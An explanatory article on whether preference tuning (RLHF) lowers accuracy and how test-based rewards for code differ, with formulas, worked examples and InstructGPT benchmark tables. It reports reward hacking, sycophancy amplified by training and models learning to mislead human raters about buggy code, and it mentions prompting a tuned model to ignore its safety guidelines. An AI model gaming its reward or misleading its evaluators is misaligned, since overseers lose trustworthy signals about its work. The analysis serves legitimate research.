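# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback reduce task accuracy, and what changes when the reward is working code?

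## Preference tuning, test-based rewards and what accuracy means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers people prefer. Developers show people two or more answers to the same request and record which one they choose. They train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and other developers of chat models soon adopted it.

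People choose answers for their correctness, but also for their clarity, warmth, length and confident tone. Critics of RLHF therefore argue that it makes models more appealing but somewhat less accurate. Code is a natural test case because a machine can run a program and check the result without relying on human preferences, and developers now train models on such checks as well as on human choices. Evaluating the critics' argument requires knowing what each stage of training rewards and what "accuracy" measures.

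### The stages of training

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these:

$$P_\theta(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to raise this probability for a vast collection of existing text. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that this objective favours statistically likely text over factually correct text. A model trained this way is also a poor assistant. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model asked "What is the capital of France?" may continue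 with more questions about capitals.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers keep the same prediction objective but switch to example conversations, so that the model learns to answer requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using a recipe that later work took as its standard. They hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 training prompts at this stage.

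For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Each pair records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not why the contractor chose it or whether either answer was right.

From these pairs the developers fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual way to connect such numbers to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

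$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead to about 95%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the recorded pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, because only the difference matters, so a high score has no absolute meaning such as "correct". If both answers in a pair are wrong, the more attractive one is still chosen, and the reward model is still trained to score it higher.

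In the last stage the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can drive the model towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

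$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two assign identical probabilities and grows as $\pi$ favours answers to which $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ assigns low probability. A large $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For InstructGPT the frozen copy was the SFT model, so the penalty did not undo changes that SFT had already made.

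This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal tuned model reweights the starting model's answers by reward. With $\beta=0.5$, if two answers were equally likely before training and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other. Whether accuracy rises depends on whether correct answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones among the answers the starting model already gives.

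*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses the solution above to rewrite the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. DPO still learns from human choices, but it trains directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, typically returning 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The model therefore learns from the program's checks instead of human preferences. Many current models go through both preference tuning and RLVR.

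### One programming problem under both signals

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python exercises. One of them illustrates the difference. The program must add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list of whole numbers, counting the first position as zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12. For a list of five 3s it is 9, and for 30, 13, 24, 321 it is 0.

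Suppose a model writes two programs. Program A is correct, but it is one dense line with no comments. Program B has helpful variable names, a comment on every step and a friendly explanation underneath, but its loop stops before reading the last number in the list.

A rater with a few minutes works through the first example by hand and finds that both programs give 12. Program B is easier to follow, so the rater picks it, and the reward model learns to score B above A. A rater need not be unusually lazy to check this little. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants judging programs in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs.

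An automated test suite runs both programs on all three examples. A returns 12, 9 and 0, passes, and earns a reward of 1. B returns 12, 6 and 0, so it fails the second example. It earns 0 under the common all-or-nothing rule, although some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed. Comments and tone have no effect on either score.

Program C handles positions properly but skips negative numbers. All three examples contain only positive numbers, so C passes and earns the full reward. Given −3, 2, 5, it returns 5 instead of 2. A test suite checks a program on only a sample of inputs, so a wrong program can pass. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced an extended version, HumanEval+, to test solutions to the same problems more strictly.

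### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that the example so far does not distinguish. True correctness, $R^*$, is what the developer wants. Human judgement, $R^{\text{human}}$, is a person's assessment of the answer, usually made alone and under time pressure. The training proxy, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the automatic score that the algorithm optimises, because having people judge every answer in a training run would be too expensive.

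In ordinary RLHF, the proxy is the reward model, which approximates human judgement, itself an imperfect guide to correctness. A rater may miss a bug, and the reward model may learn a habit from the raters, such as a preference for comments, and apply it where no rater would. In RLVR, the proxy is the test suite, which replaces the rater's judgement of each answer but still depends on whoever wrote the tests. Either proxy can allow *reward hacking*, which means earning a high $R^{\text{train}}$ without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

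$R^*$ is an ideal that researchers can only approximate. For reading questions, Wen and colleagues treated the answer chosen by several readers with no time limit as correct. For programs, they required the code to pass every test in a suite averaging 34 tests per problem. Both standards are much better than a hurried opinion, but as program C shows, even a long list of tests may miss an error.

The human approval rate is the share of all outputs that human judges accept as correct. The false positive rate is the share of *wrong* outputs that they accept, with wrongness determined by the best available standard. A test suite also has a false positive rate, and program C would be one of its false positives.

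### Measures of accuracy

Raw accuracy is the share of tasks with a checkable answer that a model gets right, whatever anyone thinks of the prose around the answer. For code the standard measures are pass@1, the chance that a single program sampled from the model passes all the tests, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs does. Chen and colleagues estimate the latter by generating $n$ programs for each problem, counting the number $c$ that pass, and averaging over problems:

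$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs drawn from the $n$ all fail. If two of ten programs pass, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ on pass@k. If one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts at each problem, the first model almost certainly solves both, while the second still solves only one. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on favoured answers, so a tuned model might gain on pass@1 while losing some of the variety that helps it on pass@k. Both measures also depend on the quality of the tests, and *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) adds that neither covers security, readability or ease of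 maintenance, which a rater might reasonably care about.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model can stay as accurate as before but become worse calibrated, for instance by expressing certainty in every answer.

An *alignment tax* is a loss of performance on other tasks that results from training a model to behave as people want. Ouyang and colleagues used the term for losses they found on public language benchmarks. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the loss a simple form. Let $C(\pi)$ be a model's average score across a set of general benchmarks that do not overlap with the preference data. The loss is then

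$$F(\pi_\theta)=C(\pi_{\text{ref}})-C(\pi_\theta)$$

and a positive value means that the tuned model does worse than the reference. Much hangs on the choice of reference. Measured from the base model, the tax includes whatever SFT cost; measured from the SFT model, it isolates the preference stage. Two papers can report different taxes for the same training run for this reason alone.

### How preference can rise while accuracy falls

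In a hypothetical case, a model attempts 100 programming problems and gets 50 right. Raters accept 40 of the right programs and 15 of the wrong ones, an approval rate of 55%. After preference tuning, the model gets only 46 right, but its programs look cleaner and come with better explanations. Raters now accept 42 of the right programs and 27 of the 54 wrong ones, so approval rises to 69%. A developer who looked only at approval would call the training a success, although accuracy has fallen by four percentage points and the false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that raters accept, has risen from 30% to 50%.

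Preference and accuracy can also diverge when no rater is deceived. Many requests, such as one for a short poem, have no correct answer, so the model can learn only from preferences. A model might get better at poems, and be widely preferred for it, while getting slightly worse at arithmetic that no rater saw. But if raters mostly reward correct answers, preference and accuracy can rise together.

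### Forgetting and misdirected reward

The invented programmer and the invented poet both lost accuracy, but for different reasons, and discussions of the alignment tax often conflate those reasons.

One claim is that further training of any kind can reduce accuracy, because the same parameters serve many skills and adjusting them for one purpose can damage another. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a frequent effect of fine-tuning. If this is the cause, the loss doesn't come from training on human preferences in particular, and training on legal documents or perfectly graded mathematics could do similar harm to a skill outside the training data.

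The other claim is that raters favour appealing answers, the reward model learns this preference, and optimisation pulls the model away from correct answers that appeal less. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. Here the model improves at what the reward measures, even on new examples, but the reward measures something other than correctness.

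Forgetting and a reward that favours wrong answers need different remedies. To reduce forgetting, developers can limit how far the model drifts during training or mix in some of the original text prediction, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Neither step corrects the reward, which requires better raters or a different signal, such as tests.

The most direct evidence would come from changing only the reward. An experiment could train two copies of one SFT model on the same problems with the same algorithm, stop both at the same KL distance from the original, and reward one for pleasing raters and the other for being correct. Similar drops in accuracy would suggest forgetting, whereas a drop only in the copy trained to please raters would suggest that the reward was responsible. The algorithm needs to stay fixed because SFT pulls a model towards text from other sources, while reinforcement learning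 adjusts answers the model already produces, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues treat the two as differing in how much they erode existing abilities. Comparing RLHF with supervised training on correct programs would change both the algorithm and the training goal.

Less controlled evidence can also help. If accuracy has already dropped after SFT, the reward model cannot be the cause, because it does not exist yet. Which tasks get worse is another clue, since forgetting should mainly affect skills that the new training left out, whereas a bad reward can harm the tasks it covers. A rising false positive rate on those tasks would point to a bad reward in particular, because forgetting gives no reason for wrong answers to become more persuasive.

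Attempts to recover a lost skill are harder to interpret. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends running the base model on the failed tasks, adding worked examples to the prompt, or asking the tuned model to ignore its safety guidelines and reason step by step. The guide calls the loss "alignment tax" if the skill comes back, a narrower use of the term than usual, and "forgetting" if it doesn't. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) cites earlier work arguing that forgetting can itself be a failure to identify the type of task, which a well-chosen prompt can reverse. A successful recovery therefore shows that the skill survived training, but not whether the reward suppressed it or any fine-tuning would have done the same.

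## Theory: when optimising a reward raises or lowers accuracy

In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used this solution in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to work out when training makes a behaviour more common. They studied sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false, but their central theorem covers any bounded property of an answer, including correctness. The accuracy calculations below apply the theorem to correctness, which Shapira et al. did not do.

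### The covariance identity

Shapira and colleagues write that solution as

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]$$

Their $\beta$ measures optimisation pressure. It is the reciprocal of the usual KL coefficient, which many papers also call $\beta$, so a KL coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to a pressure of 2. The normalising constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

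Let $g$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that the average of $g$ is the model's accuracy on the prompt. After training, that average is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the starting accuracy gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

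The covariance is positive when correct answers tend to carry larger weights $e^{\beta r}$ than wrong ones. For a yes-or-no property such as correctness, the formula becomes simpler still. If $p$ is the starting accuracy, and $m_{\text{right}}$ and $m_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average weights of correct and wrong answers, then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{right}}-m_{\text{wrong}})}{Z},\qquad Z=p\,m_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,m_{\text{wrong}}$$

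### A model that is right 40% of the time

Suppose that a model solves a programming problem 40% of the time, and that $\beta$ is 1.

In case (a), a perfect checker gives every correct program a reward of 1 and every wrong program 0. Correct programs get a weight of $e^1\approx2.718$ and wrong ones a weight of $e^0=1$. The new accuracy is

$$\frac{0.4\times2.718}{0.4\times2.718+0.6\times1}=\frac{1.087}{1.687}\approx64.4\%$$

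The identity gives the same result: $0.4\times0.6\times(2.718-1)/1.687\approx0.244$, a rise of 24.4 percentage points.

In case (b), the reward measures appeal. Correct programs score 0.5 and wrong ones, which happen to look a little nicer, score 0.7. The weights are $e^{0.5}\approx1.649$ and $e^{0.7}\approx2.014$, and accuracy falls:

$$\frac{0.4\times1.649}{0.4\times1.649+0.6\times2.014}=\frac{0.659}{1.868}\approx35.3\%$$

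Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 means that raters choose the wrong program over the correct one 55% of the time. This mild bias lowers accuracy by less than five points at this pressure. At a pressure of 5, the same gap would lower accuracy to about 20%, and at 10, to about 8%.

In case (c), the reward comes from weak tests. Every correct program passes, but so does a third of the wrong ones.

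| Program | Share before | Weight | Share × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, passes | 40% | 2.718 | 1.087 | 53.5% |
| Wrong, passes | 20% | 2.718 | 0.544 | 26.8% |
| Wrong, fails | 40% | 1 | 0.400 | 19.7% |

Accuracy rises to about 54%. The remaining 46.5% of programs are wrong, and programs that are wrong but pass the tests make up 26.8% of the total. The share of wrong programs that pass has therefore risen from 33% to about 58%. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see it rise 20 points, from 60% to 80%, when accuracy rose only about 13.5 points.

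Two thirds of the passing programs are correct after training, the same fraction as before, because training multiplied correct and wrong passing programs by the same factor. More pressure can remove the programs that fail, but not the wrong programs that earn the same reward as correct ones. Accuracy in case (c) therefore cannot exceed two thirds, whereas in case (a) it approaches 100% as pressure grows.

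### How bad tests have to be before they do harm

With a pass-or-fail reward, the condition for improvement becomes very simple. Let TPR be the share of correct programs that pass and FPR the false positive rate. Then $m_{\text{right}}=1+\text{TPR}\,(e^\beta-1)$ and $m_{\text{wrong}}=1+\text{FPR}\,(e^\beta-1)$, so

$$m_{\text{right}}-m_{\text{wrong}}=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,(e^\beta-1)$$

Accuracy rises at any optimisation pressure whenever correct programs pass the tests more often than wrong ones. In case (c) the difference in pass rates is $1-\tfrac13=\tfrac23$. If every correct program passes, even very weak tests cannot lower accuracy in this idealised setting. Tests would lower accuracy only if they failed correct programs so often that wrong ones passed at a higher rate.

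Step-by-step analyses of training arrive at the same quantity, which statisticians call Youden's index, $J$. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty checking programs, explains that $J$ scales the learning signal when the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues analysed GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their model, accuracy rises towards 100% if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and falls towards 0% if it is negative. Noise that leaves $J$ positive slows learning but does not change where it ends up. They also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python with synthetic errors added to the reward, and its accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell with the sign of $J$.

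Rad and colleagues forecast 100% accuracy, while case (c) has a ceiling of two-thirds, because the two assume different kinds of error. Rad and colleagues give every wrong answer the same chance of passing, as if someone occasionally misread the test results. Averaged over many attempts, each wrong program earns a third of a point, so its weight is $e^{1/3}\approx1.396$. Accuracy reaches about 56% at a pressure of 1 and approaches 100% as pressure grows. With a fixed test suite, the errors are consistent, so program C, which skips negative numbers, would pass the same three tests every time. Case (c) therefore describes an incomplete test suite better, and it is also more pessimistic.

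Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that repeated rounds of GRPO with a KL penalty raise the success rate above the starting model's if the checker is perfect. Success means earning the reward, so the result applies to accuracy only as far as the checker is right.

### Why a confident model barely moves

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the model is right half the time, and close to zero when it is almost always right or almost always wrong. Applying the reward from case (b), which favours wrong answers, to a model that is right 99% of the time lowers its accuracy only to about 98.8%, because the model gives few wrong answers for training to promote. Shapira and colleagues draw the same conclusion about sycophancy. If a model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes, training has little sycophantic agreement to amplify.

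This protection holds only when the pressure is moderate. At a pressure of 23, the same gap of 0.2 would lower the 99% model's accuracy to about 50%. The calculation still suggests that a misdirected reward should lower accuracy most on questions about which the starting model is unsure.

The factor also limits how much a good reward can raise accuracy. A model that is right 1% of the time reaches only about 2.7% under the perfect checker of case (a), and a model that never produces a correct answer stays at zero. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, RLVR likewise can strengthen solutions that the model already finds occasionally but cannot create new ones.

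### From biased raters to a biased reward

Case (b) took the scores as given. In RLHF they come from human choices, and Shapira and colleagues worked out which kinds of rater bias end up in them. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they divided the answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can shift one group's scores relative to the other's. Their bias statistic, $B$, is the average over these pairs of $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer.

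Their Theorem 4 assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly and that the reward model has learned those choices perfectly. Under these conditions, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting answers if and only if $B$ is positive. The proof also shows that the difference equals $B$. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, $B=\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$, so agreeing answers score 0.41 points higher on average. This difference comes from the raters' preferences, which the reward model has learned correctly.

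Human choices rarely fit the formula so neatly. Theorem 5 allows for a mismatch. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the predicted choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$\text{reward gap}\;\geq\;B-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With $B=0.41$, $\delta=0.1$ and an average error of two percentage points, the gap is at least $0.41-0.22=0.19$, so the bias remains. With an error of five points, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees a positive gap. Shapira and colleagues constructed an example with four answers in which $B$ is about 0.32 but the learned gap is slightly negative.

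Agreeing answers can win most of their comparisons with corrections and still get the lower average reward, so the win rate alone doesn't predict the reward gap. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1%. Raters then prefer agreement about 54% of the time. The log-odds of winning are about 0.41 for the first group and −4.6 for the second, so the average reward gap is $0.9\times0.41-0.1\times4.6\approx-0.09$. Light training would therefore make the model slightly less sycophantic.

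Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters much, bias should be worst when people rate answers to their own questions, since whoever wrote the false premise also judges the correction. They found that public reward models often score agreement above correction. When a test-based reward favours wrong answers, they attribute this to a fault in the checker's specification rather than to human preferences.

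They also propose a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

$$\lambda^*=\max\left\{0,\;\frac1\beta\log\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

where the two $m$'s are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this penalty yields the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result, so it disturbs the rest of training as little as possible. Applied to wrong answers in case (b), the formula gives $\log(2.014/1.649)=0.2$, which cancels the advantage exactly and returns accuracy to 40%.

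The penalty thus only restores the starting level. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false, and a model under training may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. For code, a developer who could identify wrong programs well enough to penalise them could reward the correct ones instead.

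### How a few extreme scores reverse the direction

The average reward gap determines the direction of change only when pressure is low. For small $\beta$, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, so the change in accuracy is roughly $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward. In case (b) this approximation gives $0.24\times(-0.2)=-4.8$ points, close to the exact −4.7. As $\beta$ grows, the exponential puts more weight on the highest scores, and a few answers with unusually high scores can outweigh all the others.

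Shapira and colleagues give an example of such a reversal, which adapts easily to accuracy. Let the model again start at 40%, and let every correct answer score 1. Of the wrong answers, 99 in 100 score 0, but one in 100 has some feature that the reward model wildly overvalues, and scores 6. Correct answers have by far the higher average, 1 against 0.06. Accuracy is about 42% at a pressure of 0.1 and 48% at 0.5. At a pressure of 1 it is down to 27%, and at 2 it is below 1%, because nearly all the probability has moved to the one overvalued kind of wrong answer. A developer who stopped at 0.5 would report that the reward model worked well. (The reversal can also go the other way, if a few correct answers have exceptionally high scores.)

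*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty limits this problem only if extreme errors in the reward are rare enough. The paper treats the reward as true usefulness plus an error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward by very occasionally producing a vastly overrated answer, while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no more useful. If the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, relaxing the penalty makes the model more useful.

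Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of token sequences with two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. If a model produced the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1% of its outputs, it would drift far from its starting point while its average reward rose by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, although Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of usefulness. Pass-or-fail tests avoid extreme scores because no program can earn more than 1, but they can still give a 1 to an incorrect program.

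### Best-of-N selection

A developer can also use a reward model without training the language model on it. In best-of-N selection, the model writes $N$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues derived a matching identity for this method:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]=N\,\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\;U^{N-1}\big)$$

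Here $U$ is the answer's reward quantile, the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. The identity assumes that no two answers tie for the highest reward.

Because only rank matters, a tiny difference in score can have a large effect. With the scores from case (b) and $N=4$, the system returns a correct program only if all four are correct, which happens $0.4^4\approx2.6\%$ of the time. Training on the same scores at a pressure of 1 lowers accuracy by less than five points. With the perfect checker of case (a), accuracy reaches $1-0.6^4\approx87\%$. With the weak tests of case (c) and ties broken at random, it reaches about 65%, close to the ceiling of two thirds. Real reward scores vary within each group and overlap between groups, so a gap of 0.2 would usually lower accuracy far less than in this example.

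### Over-optimisation curves

Researchers had measured how quality rises and then falls with increasing optimisation before anyone wrote down the covariance identity for sycophancy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more preference labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

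The proxy score kept improving while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. The first curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and the second at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$. The team settled on its formula with data up to $N=1{,}000$ and then confirmed it at $N=60{,}000$, a genuine prediction. Larger proxy models and more data raised the peak. A KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would have done, but did not yield a better score at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

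They attribute the shape to two kinds of error. The first is ordinary noise. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, only half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the gold score, but under their assumptions the gold score still never falls. It falls only with the second kind of error, which arises when training moves the model towards answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then apply that rule to extremely long ones.

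Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained a model with a reward equal to the number of words divided by 100. The gold score improved for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while the length reward kept rising. An earlier study had found length alone to be a good reward, but it trained for at most 400 steps. The same pattern appears in DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard.

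None of these curves measures accuracy. The gold model represents human preference, so a falling gold score means people would probably like the answers less. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what they want. If raters favour wrong answers, accuracy can fall from the start, while the gold score is still rising.

### What the theory leaves out

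The covariance identity assumes that training can change the answers to one prompt without affecting the answers to others, so it leaves out forgetting. Lambert and Calandra note in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reinforcement learning can reduce performance on tasks that the preference data do not cover. A measured loss of accuracy therefore does not prove that the covariance is negative.

Shapira and colleagues also assume unlimited preference data. In practice, according to Lambert and Calandra, reward models often agree with at most 60–75% of human choices in data held back from training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a limited set of comparisons can take a model. In their simplified setting, the achievable gain grows roughly as

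$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data helps, but slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The formula fitted their experiments well, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. For the smallest proxy model, however, plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, and they selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model.

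The identity describes a perfect optimiser, which reaches a given reward with the least possible KL divergence from the starting model. PPO only approximates this. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N selection for a similar improvement, and they point out that a model can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. The identity has no term for such changes, which might still affect accuracy on other tasks.

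## Models tested before and after preference tuning

A developer cannot tell from the covariance identity alone whether a particular model will gain or lose accuracy, but can find out by running the same tests before and after preference tuning. The best-known comparisons of this kind date from 2022 and 2023. Developers have since replaced the models involved, so the percentages are not estimates for current ones. But much of the argument over whether RLHF reduces accuracy still goes back to these results.

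### InstructGPT, stage by stage

When Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 with PPO, its scores fell on several public benchmarks, notably SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag and a French-to-English translation test. In SQuAD, the model answers questions about a passage or replies that the passage contains no answer. DROP questions are also about passages, but they require counting, sorting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description from a list. The team ran each test zero-shot, with only the task in the prompt, and few-shot, with solved examples added.

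The scores below are for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer, and BLEU is a similar measure for translations. PPO-ptx is a version of the PPO model modified to reduce losses in accuracy.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
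| SQuAD, zero-shot (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, few-shot (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Translation, zero-shot (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Translation, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On zero-shot DROP, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and about four fifths of that loss came with supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. The reward model may still have contributed to this earlier loss, because preferences influenced how long supervised training went on, though not the text that the model learned from. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT model for 16 passes over the demonstrations, although it was already overfitting after one, because further passes improved its reward-model score and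 its human ratings. They also chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score.

The zero-shot DROP result does not generalise. About two thirds of the loss on zero-shot SQuAD, and more than 85% on zero-shot translation, appeared at the PPO stage. When the DROP prompt included solved examples, the SFT model matched GPT-3 and the whole loss appeared at the PPO stage.

The scoring method may partly explain why a few solved examples restore the SFT model's score. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". If a model replies, "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44," it is correct, but only three of its twelve words match the reference, so by a plain word count its F1 is 0.4. A model that has learned to answer in helpful sentences would lose points this way until the prompt included examples of short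 answers. This is an inference from the scoring rule, and it fits the SFT model better than the PPO model, whose few-shot scores stayed low.

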